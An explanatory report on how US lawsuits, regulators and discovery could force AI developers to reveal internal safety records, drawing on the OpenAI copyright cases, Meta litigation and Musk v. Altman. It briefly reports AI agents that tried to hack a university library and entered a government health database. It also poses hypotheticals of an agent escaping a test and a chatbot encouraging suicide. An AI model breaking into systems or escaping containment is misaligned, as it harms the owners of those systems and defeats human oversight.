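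That gives someone who fears an AI catastrophe a small chance of being able to sue. In 2025 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, put the chance of AI's future going "really, really badly" at one in four. That risk is substantial, but it covers the future of AI as a whole, so a plaintiff would struggle to show that the harm was imminent or to trace it to one company. Lawyers in Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?* doubted that anyone could sue to prevent such a disaster.

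State courts set their own rules on standing. The Institute for Legal Reform (2022) considers this enough of a threat to business that it devotes a chapter to defending against "no-injury" suits there. On November 12, 2026, four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX in a California court to stop them from developing or deploying new models. *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026) reports that the groups say they were injured by having to divert resources from other work to deal with the dangers of AI.

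California's unfair competition law requires a private plaintiff to have lost money or property. In 2023 the state's supreme court ruled that an organisation can meet this test by spending money to counter a practice that threatens its mission, as long as it doesn't count money spent on the lawsuit itself. The US Supreme Court rejected a similar theory in 2024, when doctors' groups challenged the approval of an abortion drug. The nonprofits therefore have a much better chance of reaching discovery in San Francisco's state court than in the federal one.

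### Proof of injury

A plaintiff who has standing must still prove actual harm to win a negligence claim. Suppose a factory carelessly stores explosives next to a school for ten years and they never go off. The parents might persuade a judge to order the factory to move the explosives, but the pupils have no negligence claim for the years they spent at risk.

Some states make an exception by letting healthy people sue for the cost of medical monitoring after a company has wrongfully exposed them to a toxic substance. The 1999 West Virginia ruling that helped DuPont's neighbours sue over C8 required plaintiffs to show that they had significant exposure to a proven hazard, that it raised their risk of serious disease, and that a test could detect the disease early.

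Some other states don't let healthy people sue for the cost of medical monitoring. In 2013 New York's highest court turned down healthy long-term smokers who wanted Philip Morris to pay for lung scans. The judges feared that claims from tens of millions of healthy people would use up money needed for the sick. Even in West Virginia, which allows them, such claims would be hard to apply to AI, because a person living with the risk of an AI catastrophe has no measurable exposure and no test to take.

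### Facts the plaintiff does not have yet

The complaint must also pass the plausibility test from *Twombly* and *Iqbal*. In *Twombly*, customers accused regional telephone companies of agreeing not to compete, mainly because each had stayed out of the others' territory. The Supreme Court ended the case because the companies could just as well have made that choice separately. In *Iqbal*, a man detained after the September 11 attacks alleged that senior officials had singled people out by race and religion. The Court found the allegation too bare and said that conclusions alone do not "unlock the doors of discovery". Both complaints lacked facts about private agreements or intentions, the kind of facts discovery is good at finding.

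If a plaintiff had alleged only that DuPont knew C8 was dangerous, the complaint would have had the same weakness, because the supporting facts were in the company's files.

The plausibility test is less severe in practice than it sounds. Plaintiffs can allege some facts "on information and belief" when only the defendant has the proof, and many injury claims don't depend on what the company knew. A patient who had a heart attack while taking Vioxx, for example, could rely on a published trial. Minnesota's supreme court has declined to adopt the test.

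AI developers also publish far more about the dangers of their products than cigarette makers did. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), filed by the four nonprofits, relies heavily on the companies' own warnings. Those warnings make the general danger easy to plead, but an injured person would still need facts connecting a particular failure by one developer to their injury.

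A few states let people investigate before they sue. In Texas, Rule 202 allows a court to order a deposition to investigate a possible claim if the likely benefit outweighs the burden, or if the deposition may prevent a failure or delay of justice. Texas courts disagree about whether the rule also covers documents. It doesn't help with a purely future harm, because the state's supreme court ruled in 2016 that these depositions can't be used to investigate a claim that is not yet ripe, meaning one over an injury that may never happen. The federal equivalent, Rule 27, is for preserving testimony that might otherwise be lost, and plaintiffs cannot use it to find out whether they have a claim.

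### Why a rare catastrophe is different

The companies whose internal files became public had sold products that hurt, or allegedly hurt, thousands of identifiable people. The harm also recurred, so when one plaintiff lost or ran out of money, another could sue with better evidence. The tobacco companies still had plenty of money when Minnesota sued.

A rare catastrophe may produce no plaintiff for decades, even if the company is running a serious risk and has recorded it in its files. If the catastrophe has a 1% chance of happening each year, the chance that it has not happened is about 90% after ten years (0.99^10) and still about 61% after fifty.

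If the harm does happen, the company may be unable to pay for it. Writing in Noema, the law professor Gabriel Weil imagines an AI system that kills a million people. At $10 million a death, a round figure close to the values US agencies use to judge safety rules, the harm would be $10 trillion. *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Anthropic was worth $1.5 trillion when it sold shares to the public on November 19, 2026. A company of that size could lose everything and cover only 15% of the damage.

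This is the judgment-proof problem, and it weakens the incentive to be careful. Suppose the company can halve a 1% yearly risk of this disaster for $20 billion a year. That would save the public $50 billion a year in expected harm but the company's owners only $7.5 billion, so they would refuse on financial grounds. They might still agree for other reasons, such as fear for their own lives. Insurance may not solve this problem. The nonprofits' complaint cites an Anthropic share filing saying that the whole insurance industry may be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

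A company's files can still become public after it goes bankrupt. Purdue, for example, agreed to publish far more documents than most solvent companies have. But documents released after a catastrophe come too late to warn the people it harmed.

Smaller accidents may come first, and they produce plaintiffs. The complaint lists several from 2026, including an AI agent that tried to hack the University of New Mexico's digital library and another that got into an Australian government health database. A library that spent a few thousand dollars checking its servers would have an injury to sue over, and its suit could obtain the developer's records on how the agent got out. But the suit would cost far more than the library could recover.

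### Routes that need no injured person

Officials, investors and business rivals can demand company records without finding anyone whom the product has hurt.

| Who asks | What they need first | What they can demand | What the public can read |
|---|---|---|---|
| State attorney general | Grounds to investigate a breach of consumer law | Documents, written answers and testimony, often before suing | Usually little until the state sues |
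| Federal Trade Commission | Grounds to investigate an unfair or deceptive practice | Documents, written answers and testimony | Any complaint or settlement, seldom the documents |
| Investors in a securities suit | A loss on their shares and a detailed account of what was misleading | Full discovery, but only after the motion to dismiss fails | Unsealed filings and trial exhibits |
| Stockholder of a Delaware company | A credible basis to suspect mismanagement | Board minutes and other formal records | Usually nothing unless the stockholder sues |
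| Competitor or co-founder | A business loss or a broken promise | Whatever bears on that dispute | Unsealed filings and trial exhibits |

A state can investigate before any victim hires a lawyer, and it can go on to full discovery, as Minnesota did against the tobacco companies. But a company may give investigators very little. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports that, in a suit filed on November 16, 2026, California alleged that OpenAI had answered its subpoenas with "a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted messages.

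#### The Federal Trade Commission

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, can act before anyone is hurt if a practice is "likely to cause" substantial injury. On October 14, 2026, it sent Anthropic and OpenAI civil investigative demands, a kind of subpoena. Each ran to more than 50 pages and requested documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies (Curi, *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*, 2026). The agency confirmed the subpoenas but declined to say more (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). On October 26, it also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives (Curi, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, 2026).

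These demands probably come closest to what a plaintiff would ask for in discovery. The public may never see the answers, though, because federal law exempts material the FTC obtains this way from freedom of information requests. If a company petitions the agency to narrow a demand, the petition generally becomes public and shows what the two sides dispute. A change in White House policy could also end or expand the investigation, since the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, helps lead President Trump's AI task force.

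#### Shareholders

In an ordinary federal case, the judge decides whether to pause discovery until ruling on the motion to dismiss. In securities cases, a 1995 law pauses it automatically, with narrow exceptions, though the company must preserve its evidence in the meantime. Without access to the company's documents, investors alleging fraud must also plead facts that strongly suggest it meant to deceive them or was reckless.

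Anthropic's new shareholders could sue more easily, because a company is liable for a materially false statement in the papers it files to sell shares, whether or not it knew the statement was false. Anthropic's warnings about catastrophe would be a good defence against a claim that it hid the general danger, but not against a claim that it hid a particular test result. Investors usually sue after bad news has brought the share price down, so their suits are more useful for adding detail to a story that is already partly public than for uncovering a secret.

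Delaware law lets a stockholder inspect a company's records for a proper purpose, such as investigating suspected mismanagement. After contaminated ice cream from Blue Bell Creameries killed three people in 2015, a stockholder used this right to obtain board records, then sued, alleging that the directors had failed to monitor food safety. The state's supreme court let the suit proceed in 2019, partly because the minutes showed no regular discussion of it. Since 2025 the law has largely limited inspections to formal records such as minutes and board papers. A stockholder in an AI company incorporated in Delaware could find out whether the directors had received a safety report, but would have trouble getting the engineers' emails about it.

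#### Competitors and co-founders

Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI, sued it for allegedly abandoning the nonprofit mission he had funded. He did not have to show that ChatGPT had hurt him. Plaintiffs like Musk can afford a long lawsuit and may want to embarrass a rival, so they have less reason than an injured customer to agree to keep what they find secret. But they can demand safety records only if those are relevant to the business dispute, and a competitor that sues can usually be made to hand over its own files too.

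### Weil's proposal

Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* proposes that courts make developers pay for catastrophic risk before a catastrophe happens. When an AI system causes a smaller harm that its developer can pay for, the court would add punitive damages to reflect the larger disaster that the same conduct risked.

Suppose each release of a model has a 1-in-100 chance of causing a $10 million accident and a 1-in-2-million chance of causing the $10 trillion disaster. The expected cost of the disaster is $5 million per release. Because only one release in a hundred leads to an accident, courts would have to award $500 million in punitive damages per accident for the developer to bear that full expected cost.

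This would change which cases lawyers bring and what they could request. Few firms would spend years searching a developer's files to recover a hacked library's cleanup costs, but many would for a share of $500 million. To calculate the award, the court would need to know how likely the disaster had been and how closely it was connected to the accident, so the developer's own risk estimates and test results would become central evidence.

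Weil's *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* also proposes strict liability, under which the injured person need not prove that the company was careless. That makes a case easier to win but removes one reason to ask what the company knew. Plaintiffs would then seek internal research mainly to support their claims for punitive damages.

Weil's proposal faces serious legal obstacles. Punitive damages normally require malicious or reckless conduct, and Weil would award them without it. The award in the example is also fifty times the compensation, and the Supreme Court said in 2003 that few awards of ten times or more would be constitutional. The Court has sometimes also considered the harm that conduct could have caused, which gives Weil an argument, but applying that reasoning to a one-in-two-million chance would extend it a long way. Judges and juries would have to estimate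 that chance with little evidence except disputed expert testimony. A developer might also stop writing down its internal estimates if it knew they would determine the damages.

Weil also concedes that liability could push companies to eliminate the small accidents that serve as warnings, without making a catastrophe much less likely. Weil would therefore allow punitive damages only to the extent that the cheapest ways of preventing more accidents would also reduce the catastrophic risk. If a chatbot gives bad medical advice, a filter on medical questions might fix the problem without making the model any easier to control, so the patient would get little or nothing in punitive damages. Someone harmed by an agent that had escaped from a test might get a large punitive award, and that case would open the developer's records on containment.

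Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung think tort law should mainly fill gaps until proper regulation arrives. Weil (2024) replies in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* that liability directly addresses the central problem of developers imposing risks on other people. On access to records, the case for regulation is stronger, because a regulator can ask for test results before any accident. Punitive damages require an accident first, and the first serious one might be catastrophic.

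Weil's current framework partly addresses this problem by requiring developers to carry more liability insurance as their models' dangerous capabilities increase, according to the announcement of a talk at Harvard College (2026). An insurer would want to see the test results before setting a price, but would have no reason to publish them.

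## Which AI safety records could a court order a developer to hand over?

A plaintiff whose suit survives a motion to dismiss could probably obtain most of an AI developer's safety records, as long as they bear on the alleged harm. American law gives no special protection to the test results, transcripts and reports a developer produces when testing a model's abilities and behavior. Developers can object that the files contain trade secrets, private conversations or dangerous information, but judges can usually address this by limiting who reads them. Objections based on privilege or relevance are harder to overcome, and records about the most severe risks often fail the relevance test.

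The best evidence of which kinds of record a court will order an AI developer to produce comes from copyright suits against OpenAI, in which authors and news organisations have obtained training data, staff messages and chat logs. Because these suits concern copying, they reveal nothing about any hazards the company may have found.

### The records and the tests

Before releasing a model, a developer tests it for dangerous abilities and behaviour. Red-teamers try to provoke harmful answers, and their transcripts record what worked. Managers review the results and decide whether to release the model. After release, the developer logs incidents, stores users' chats and replaces the model with newer versions.

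The table applies the same tests to each kind of record. A company has "control" of any record it holds or has a legal right to obtain, even if someone else stores it.

| Record | Relevance: what it could prove | Burden | Control | Privilege | Trade secrets, privacy and danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation reports | What the developer knew before release | Low | Developer | Weak for routine tests | Test methods; weapons tests may be dangerous |
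| Red-team transcripts | How easily the model failed | Moderate | Developer, contractors | Strong only if lawyers designed the tests for a lawsuit | Working attacks, sometimes harmful instructions |
| Release-review minutes | Who knew, and why they went ahead | Low | Developer | Often mixed with legal advice | Business plans |
| Incident logs | Earlier warnings of the same failure | Low to moderate | Developer | Stronger once someone threatens to sue | Users' details, security weaknesses |
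| User chats | What the model said, and how often | Low for one user, high for millions | Developer, user | None | Mainly privacy |
| Model versions | Whether the failure happens again | High | Developer | None | A very valuable trade secret; theft could be dangerous |
| Staff messages | What individuals thought | High without limits on names and dates | Developer; personal phones are disputed | Judged message by message | Private matters |
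| Outside evaluators' reports | That someone independent warned the company | Low | Developer, evaluator, sometimes a government | Weak unless lawyers hired the evaluator | Same as evaluation reports |

A developer's control over files on its own systems is seldom in doubt, but courts disagree about whether an employer controls messages on its employees' phones. *Opinion & Order Re* (Wang, 2025) deals with a dispute over how OpenAI had collected text and social media messages. Former employees may also hold useful papers. In November 2025, authors suing OpenAI went to court to obtain the files of Anthropic's founders, several of whom had worked at OpenAI (Soni, 2025, *Authors Suing OpenAI Over ChatGPT Want Anthropic Founders’ Files*).

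A plaintiff who wants an outside evaluator's report can ask the developer for its copy or subpoena the evaluator. A judge can order either one to hand over the report even if their contract makes it confidential.

### What judges have ordered from OpenAI

On January 27, 2025, a federal judge in California ordered OpenAI to give authors a complete dataset it had used to train GPT-4. OpenAI had offered only documents longer than 20,000 words, arguing that producing everything would be burdensome and less secure. The judge kept the dataset's size and technical details sealed and told both sides to update their security rules, according to the law firm Debevoise's *AI Discovery Battles Heat Up* (2025). In The New York Times's suit, the court had already let the plaintiffs inspect ChatGPT's source code in a room with no internet connection. In both cases, the plaintiffs got access to the material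 under security restrictions.

On October 1, 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang rejected OpenAI's privilege claims over most of the disputed Slack messages and emails from its staff, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Must Produce Slack Messages About IP Risks, Data Deletion* (2025). One Slack channel concerned deleting books that came from Library Genesis, a pirate library. Lawyers belonged to the channel, but most of the messages were "plainly devoid of any request for legal advice", according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *OpenAI loses yet another discovery motion* (2025). A lawyer's only contribution was to rename the channel from "excise-libgen" to "project-clear". Adding a lawyer to a safety team's channel would probably not make its messages privileged either.

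On November 24, Wang also ordered OpenAI to produce its lawyers' communications about the deletion, which Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Must Disclose Attorney Messages in Copyright Lawsuit* (2025) reported could help prove wilful infringement. She thought OpenAI had waived attorney-client privilege by saying in a letter that it deleted the two book datasets "due to their non-use". District Judge Sidney Stein set her order aside on February 6, 2026, holding in *Opinion & Order* (2026) that the phrase did not waive privilege because it revealed no legal advice. He agreed with Wang that the crime-fraud exception did not apply, but he called it improper for OpenAI's lawyers to stop a witness from answering a question about nonprivileged facts behind the deletion.

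The largest orders concerned users' chats. On November 7, 2025, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce 20 million conversations with identifying details removed. She refused to reconsider in December because OpenAI had not shown how users' privacy was still at risk after those removals and under the protective order (Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Fails to Halt Disclosure of 20 Million ChatGPT Logs* (2025)). OpenAI (2025) also objected to giving the authors the same logs. Stein upheld the orders on January 5, 2026, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider (2026). OpenAI had wanted to search the sample itself and hand over only the conversations that involved the plaintiffs' work, but Stein replied that no case law required a judge to choose the least burdensome form of discovery.

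On March 9, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs and portions of the journal kept by its president, Greg Brockman (Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026)). The journal had come to light in Elon Musk's suit against the company. In May she ordered OpenAI to hand over depositions that Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and Microsoft's chief executive Satya Nadella had given in Musk's case. MLex's *US judge in copyright case orders OpenAI to produce depositions* (2026) reported that she found them relevant to OpenAI's efforts to commercialise its work and useful for checking whether the witnesses later contradicted themselves.

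The privacy ruling may not fully apply to an injury case. If one conversation in a thousand mentioned suicide, a sample of 20 million would contain 20,000 such conversations, enough to show how the model usually responds to them. But people describing a suicidal crisis may include details that identify them even without a name, so a judge would have more reason to narrow the sample or let only experts read it.

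### Project Giraffe

The closest thing to a dispute over safety tests concerns Project Giraffe, OpenAI's internal work on "regurgitation", in which a model reproduces text from its training data. OpenAI built a filter to block such output and ran related evaluations. Like self-harm evaluations, these tests measured an unwanted behaviour that could expose the company to lawsuits.

In February 2026 a judge ordered OpenAI to answer questions about Project Giraffe, according to *Judge Seeks Clarity On OpenAI's 'Project Giraffe' For IP Suit* (Moreno, 2026). OpenAI had already sent an employee, Vinnie Monaco, to testify about it. A company called to testify through a representative must prepare that person, and the answers bind the company. *Opinion & Order Re* (Wang, 2026) found that Monaco had prepared for two to five hours, speaking only to lawyers. He could not estimate how many evaluations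 OpenAI had run on its filter. He said "don't know" more than 40 times, and OpenAI's lawyer objected more than 200 times. The judge ordered OpenAI to produce Monaco for another three and a half hours and postponed a decision on sanctions.

The second deposition, on April 8, led to a motion for sanctions on July 9. In the motion, the News Plaintiffs (2026) accuse OpenAI of hiding for two years that it could search its training data and chat logs for their articles. OpenAI told the court in September 2024 that it had no tools to search the training data efficiently. According to the motion, Project Giraffe staff had built tools for this, and by June 2023 had compiled 78 million conversations with personal details removed.

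According to the motion, OpenAI first produced the 20 million chats in December 2025 with more than 19 billion redactions, over a thousand for each of the roughly 15 million redacted logs. Wang called the result "unusable". OpenAI produced a version with fewer redactions a week before fact discovery ended.

The plaintiffs asked the court to bar OpenAI from relying on the sample, to treat it as established that ChatGPT's logs showed substantial copying of their articles, and to tell the jury so. Mealey's *OpenAI Defends Actions Against News Plaintiffs’ Discovery Sanctions Motion* (2026) reports that OpenAI responded on August 14 that the plaintiffs had mischaracterised events and were complaining about routine practices in a heavily litigated case. The complaints about the witness and the redactions are the strongest, because Wang had already criticised both. The accusation of deliberate concealment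 depends largely on testimony blacked out in the public version of the motion.

Someone suing over a dangerous model could face the same difficulty. Only the developer knows which tests it has run and what it calls them, so a plaintiff may have to question several employees to learn what to request. The timing of a test can matter too. The news organisations asked for evaluations OpenAI had run after they sued, or at least a list of them in a privilege log. Wang denied the request but left them free to ask again.

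### When lawyers direct the tests

Having its lawyers commission the tests would only partly help a developer keep bad results out of discovery, because privilege protects what a client and lawyer tell each other but not the underlying facts. If a model gave dangerous advice in 30 of 100 tests, a memo reporting this result to the general counsel may be privileged, but the plaintiff's lawyer can still ask an engineer under oath how many tests the model failed.

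In the Minnesota tobacco case, Judge Fitzpatrick viewed safety research as part of a manufacturer's ordinary business, which suggests that routine safety tests would not be privileged. AI developers test every major model before release and publish some of the results to reassure customers, which makes it hard for them to argue that they run the tests for their lawyers. However, Fitzpatrick was a state trial judge, so other courts don't have to follow him.

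Later courts have ordered some companies to hand over reports of their internal investigations and allowed others to withhold them. After a 2019 data breach at Capital One, a security firm investigated under the direction of the bank's lawyers. A federal court ordered the bank to produce the firm's report because it already had a contract with the firm for similar work and would have needed much the same report without a lawsuit. The bank had also shared the report with about fifty employees. An AI developer that hires its usual security contractor after an accident could easily be ordered to hand over the report for the same reasons.

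In 2014, however, a federal appeals court protected the records of an internal investigation by the defence contractor Kellogg Brown & Root, even though regulations required the company to have a compliance programme. The court found it sufficient that getting legal advice was one of the investigation's significant purposes. In 2009 California's supreme court, whose rulings would apply to many suits against AI developers, protected a lawyer's entire letter to the retailer Costco, including the facts in it. A plaintiff in California would have to get the facts in such a letter from the original test files or witnesses.

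Lawyers' own experiments have better protection. In *Tremblay v. OpenAI*, authors attached ChatGPT summaries of their books to their complaint, and OpenAI asked for every prompt their side had tried, including those that did not support the claims. Akin Gump's *Court Protects AI Prompt Testing as Work Product in Copyright Suit* (2026) covers the 2024 ruling, which treated the prompts as work product because they reflected the lawyers' thinking about the case. A developer's lawyers could claim the same protection for prompts they wrote after an accident to prepare a defence, but they would struggle to claim it for the red-team prompts that a safety team runs before every release.

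Keeping tests privileged also limits a company's defence, because it cannot show a jury the favourable part of a privileged investigation and withhold the rest. OpenAI protected its lawyers' messages about the deleted books partly by promising not to argue that it had believed in good faith that its conduct was legal. Stein's decision, which Whitford (2026) called reassuring for AI companies in *OpenAI privilege order precludes difficult defense calculus for AI companies*, may be less reassuring in safety cases. A copyright defendant can rely on other defences, such as fair use, but a developer accused of carelessly releasing a dangerous model will usually want to show how carefully it tested the model.

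The outcome would be hardest to predict if a developer handed tests to its lawyers as soon as the results looked bad. That would resemble the tobacco industry's "lawyers' special projects", but a plaintiff would first have to find out that the developer had done this.

### Should safety audits be privileged?

Companies have long argued that they would examine themselves more honestly if nobody could use the results against them, but courts have mostly refused to create a privilege protecting those results. In *Dowling v. American Hawaiian Cruises* (1992), a federal appeals court declined to protect the minutes of a ship's safety meetings held before an accident. It reasoned that companies have many other reasons to review safety, above all to avoid accidents that lead to lawsuits. The minutes of an AI developer's release reviews look very similar, so the same reasoning could apply to them.

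Legislatures have sometimes been more willing to protect self-testing. Since 1996, American lenders that voluntarily test themselves for discrimination have been able to keep the results privileged if they correct any likely violations they find. The privilege does not cover the loan files, and a lender loses it by using the results in its own defence. A similar law for AI could protect the report of a voluntary test but leave users' chats, incident logs and the model itself open to discovery. The correction requirement would be hard to apply, because developers often don't know how to remove a dangerous behaviour reliably.

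The best argument for an audit privilege is that fear of exposure discourages research, as it apparently did at Philip Morris and Meta. But a privilege might not change a company's decision about whether to test. In the earlier invented example, the expected cost was $45 million for testing and $20 million for not testing. If a privilege halved the $200 million cost of finding a hazard, the expected cost of testing would still be $25 million. Testing would be cheaper than not testing only if the privilege cut the cost of finding a hazard to below $75 million.

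A privilege would deny injured people evidence that they can now obtain. The case for it is also weaker for test scores than for written opinions. Developers need the scores to improve and sell their models, whereas an employee who expects a jury to read the meeting minutes may well keep quiet about doubts. A privilege for voluntary tests would not cover work that the law requires. For example, California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires the largest developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments.

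Other proposals would protect developers from liability itself. The federal RISE Act, a bill introduced in June 2025, would shield developers from some suits over professionals' use of AI if they published details of how their models work and where they fail. SB 813, a California bill from the same year, would originally have given developers a defence against injury claims if a private body had certified their models. Supporters say such safe harbours reward good practice and give companies clearer rules. But if a judge can dismiss a suit because the developer qualifies for protection, as with preemption in the Roundup cases, the plaintiff never gets to compare what the developer published with its internal records.

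Reduced penalties seem better than secrecy as a way to encourage companies to audit themselves. Since 1995, the EPA has offered them to companies that find, report and correct their own violations, without making the audits secret. An AI regulator that did the same could learn about hazards early, and injured people could still ask a court for the evidence.

### A suicide case and a bioweapon test

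Suppose a teenager dies by suicide after months of conversations with a chatbot, and his parents sue the developer for negligence, defective design and failure to warn. They ask for the developer's evaluations of how the model responds to users who talk about killing themselves.

The request clearly passes the relevance test. The results could show that the developer knew the model sometimes encouraged self-harm, or that an earlier version handled such conversations better. Only the developer has the reports, and the burden of producing them is small because they already exist and a few people could collect them in days. Most of the testing is routine, so it is unlikely to be privileged, and a protective order can protect the trade secrets. A judge might limit the request to the version the boy used and the one before it.

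The parents also ask for tests of whether the same model could help someone make a biological weapon. That request would probably fail, because a model's knowledge of viruses does not make it more or less likely that the model encouraged a suicide. In the copyright litigation, although the dispute concerned AI and journalism, Wang refused OpenAI and Microsoft's request for material on The New York Times's own use of AI because it did not bear on their fair use defence (SDNY Blog's *New York Times AI Use Not Relevant to Microsoft’s Fair Use Defense*).

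The parents could reply that the weapons tests would reveal a habit of ignoring warnings, which would support punitive damages. But the Supreme Court ruled in 2003 that courts may not base punitive damages on a defendant's dissimilar acts. Their best chance would be to tie both subjects to the release decision. If they alleged that managers cut short all safety testing to beat a rival, the schedule and staffing of the weapons tests would become relevant, though the results might not. The minutes of a single meeting might also cover both risks, and some judges don't let companies black out parts of a relevant document just because those parts concern something else.

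State courts may allow somewhat broader discovery. California's rule covers the "subject matter" of a case, a phrase the federal rule dropped in 2015. Even so, a judge would probably define the subject as the boy's death and how the chatbot handled it.

The most common suits therefore don't reach the records about severe risks. A developer could face hundreds of claims over copyright and self-harm without any plaintiff having grounds to request the results of its weapons tests. Those results would become relevant if the model helped someone carry out an attack, or if investors accused the company of misleading them about its safeguards. They would also be central to the California suit by four nonprofits to stop the development of new models, if a judge lets it reach discovery.

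### Old models, secure rooms and records held elsewhere

A court can order a developer to produce a model only if the model still exists. Companies retire models often, and an injured person may sue a year or more after using one. In November 2025, Anthropic promised to preserve the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists, except in extreme cases. But weights alone may not reproduce what a user saw, because the answer also depended on the developer's hidden instructions, any safety filters running that day, and any stored information about the user. The 88 million logs in the copyright case were valuable because they predated OpenAI's filter. Later chats might have made regurgitation look rarer than it had been.

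Even an identical copy of a model can answer the same prompt differently, because a language model's output is partly random. If a model produces a dangerous reply once in a thousand tries, an expert who repeats the prompt 100 times has only about a 10% chance of seeing it. It takes about 3,000 tries to reach 95%. So if a developer fails to reproduce a harmful conversation in a few dozen attempts, that is only weak evidence that it never happened, and the original log is much better evidence.

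A judge may let experts test a model in a secure room instead of giving them a copy. Such inspection can be slow. In the copyright litigation, the News Plaintiffs had to travel across the country repeatedly to examine the training data on OpenAI's laptops in San Francisco. OpenAI also refused for months to produce 78 million chats, then told the plaintiffs that the chats had been available for inspection since April 2025, which they had not known. A developer that monitored its own computers during model testing could also see which prompts the other side's experts were trying, so the court would have to limit that monitoring without letting anyone copy the model.

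A court can usually order a developer to hand over records held abroad if the developer controls them, although foreign privacy law can complicate this. When Wang ended the log preservation order in October 2025, the agreed terms let OpenAI stop keeping most of the saved logs from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York (2025)). A plaintiff looking for evidence about European users could find that the company had legitimately deleted it.

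Governments also test AI models. A plaintiff can ask the developer for its copy of a government report, but getting the report from the agency is harder. American agencies decide under their own rules whether to provide evidence in private suits, and a plaintiff who is refused has to challenge the decision in court. For a British agency's files, the plaintiff would generally need help from a British court, and Britain rejects broad requests for pretrial documents.

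The US government can also invoke the state secrets privilege to keep the results of classified tests out of a case, even when the developer is willing to produce them. In 2024 the National Nuclear Security Administration tested one of Anthropic's models in a top-secret environment to see whether the model could reveal dangerous information about nuclear weapons.

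## What have lawsuits shown so far about AI developers' internal safety findings?

Lawsuits have so far made public very little of what AI developers found when they tested their own models. The injury and state suits against OpenAI are still at an early stage, and most of what the public knows about them comes from users' chats, former employees and the company's own announcements. The litigation against Meta is several years further along and gives some idea of what a technology company's internal research looks like when it comes out in court.

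### Meta's research on teenagers

States began investigating Meta after Frances Haugen leaked its studies of teenagers in 2021, and a large group of them sued the company on October 24, 2023. They had to black out many paragraphs of their 233-page complaint because Meta had marked the information confidential. A month later, Meta agreed to let the public read much of the blacked-out text.

According to Axios' *How Washington and other states say Meta knowingly hurt kids* (2023), the states alleged that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had vetoed a ban on image filters that imitate plastic surgery. Meta had consulted 21 independent experts, who warned of potentially severe effects on adolescents and people with eating disorders. The complaint also quoted an internal document saying that phone notifications made teenagers inattentive and less productive. New Mexico sued separately in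 December 2023. By January 17, 2024, employee messages and presentations from 2020 and 2021 were public, and the state cited them as evidence that Meta knew children were at risk (Fortune, 2024).

A filing unsealed in November 2025 described Project Mercury, a 2020 experiment in which people who gave up Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness. The plaintiffs say Meta dropped the work instead of publishing it. Meta replied that the method was flawed. It may have been, because people who know they have quit may expect to feel better, but that flaw would also have been a good reason to run a better experiment.

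In March 2026, a New Mexico jury imposed $375 million in penalties on Meta, and a Los Angeles jury found that Meta and YouTube had negligently designed apps that harmed a young woman. A New Mexico court added a $567 million fund in August, bringing the state's total to nearly $1 billion, according to EPIC, a privacy group. These verdicts establish that Meta was liable on the claims the juries heard, but not that the plaintiffs have interpreted every quoted document correctly.

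#### The August settlement

Four states took Meta to trial in Oakland, California, in August 2026. Their case relied heavily on internal research obtained through discovery, according to EPIC. Meta settled the day after a lawyer asked the head of Instagram about his team's efforts to "limit" his access to data on teenagers' safety (Engadget's *Legal experts say Meta's settlement puts YouTube, TikTok and Snap on notice*). The question does not prove that anyone kept data from him, and the settlement meant that no jury would decide whether anyone had.

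Meta agreed to pay 52 attorneys general up to $17.1 billion, about $5 billion of which depends on its competitors accepting similar terms. It also agreed to limit teenagers' use of its apps at night. It denied the allegations and presented the deal as a new industry standard that it had set with the states (Meta, 2026).

The settlement terms described in *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) don't require Meta to publish its internal documents. An independent auditor can examine the company's raw data, documents and messages, but the states apparently have to keep the audit reports confidential. In *Assessing the Landmark Meta Settlement* (Hendrix, 2026), Matthew Lawrence worries that the auditor will check whether Meta has introduced the promised features, not whether fewer teenagers use the apps compulsively. Alissa Cooper, in the same discussion, thinks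 the states could still add measures of harm to the auditor's work plan. Meta has talked about donating data to a research foundation, but she saw nothing in the settlement requiring it to.

Minnesota used its tobacco settlement to open an archive, whereas these states obtained money, design changes and a private audit. More of Meta's documents may still come out, because the states' settlement does not end the suits by individuals and school districts. But those suits can also settle, as Meta, Google, TikTok and Snap did in May in the first federal school-district test case, according to the Tech Oversight Project (2026), a campaign group.

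### Testimony in Musk v. Altman

Elon Musk's suit over OpenAI's nonprofit mission went to trial in Oakland in late April 2026. OpenAI's safety practices mattered only as evidence about that mission, and the judge said the trial was not about the safety risks of AI.

Even so, the jury heard a lot about safety. Rosie Campbell, a former employee, testified that OpenAI had become more focused on products. She said it had dissolved her team, which studied the risks of highly capable AI, and another team that worked on keeping such systems under human control (The Mendocino Voice (2026)). Natasha McCauley, a former director, said in a recorded deposition that the board had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us". The jury also heard testimony that a version of GPT-4 was released in India before OpenAI's internal safety board had reviewed it.

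Musk's lawyer Steven Molo also contended at the trial that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and falsely told others that it did not need one. Molo asked David Schizer, an expert on nonprofit governance, to assume this was true. Schizer answered that a board cannot accept such conduct, even if the model turns out to be safe. He was giving an opinion on how boards should behave and had no knowledge of whether Altman had done this, so his testimony is not evidence for Molo's claim.

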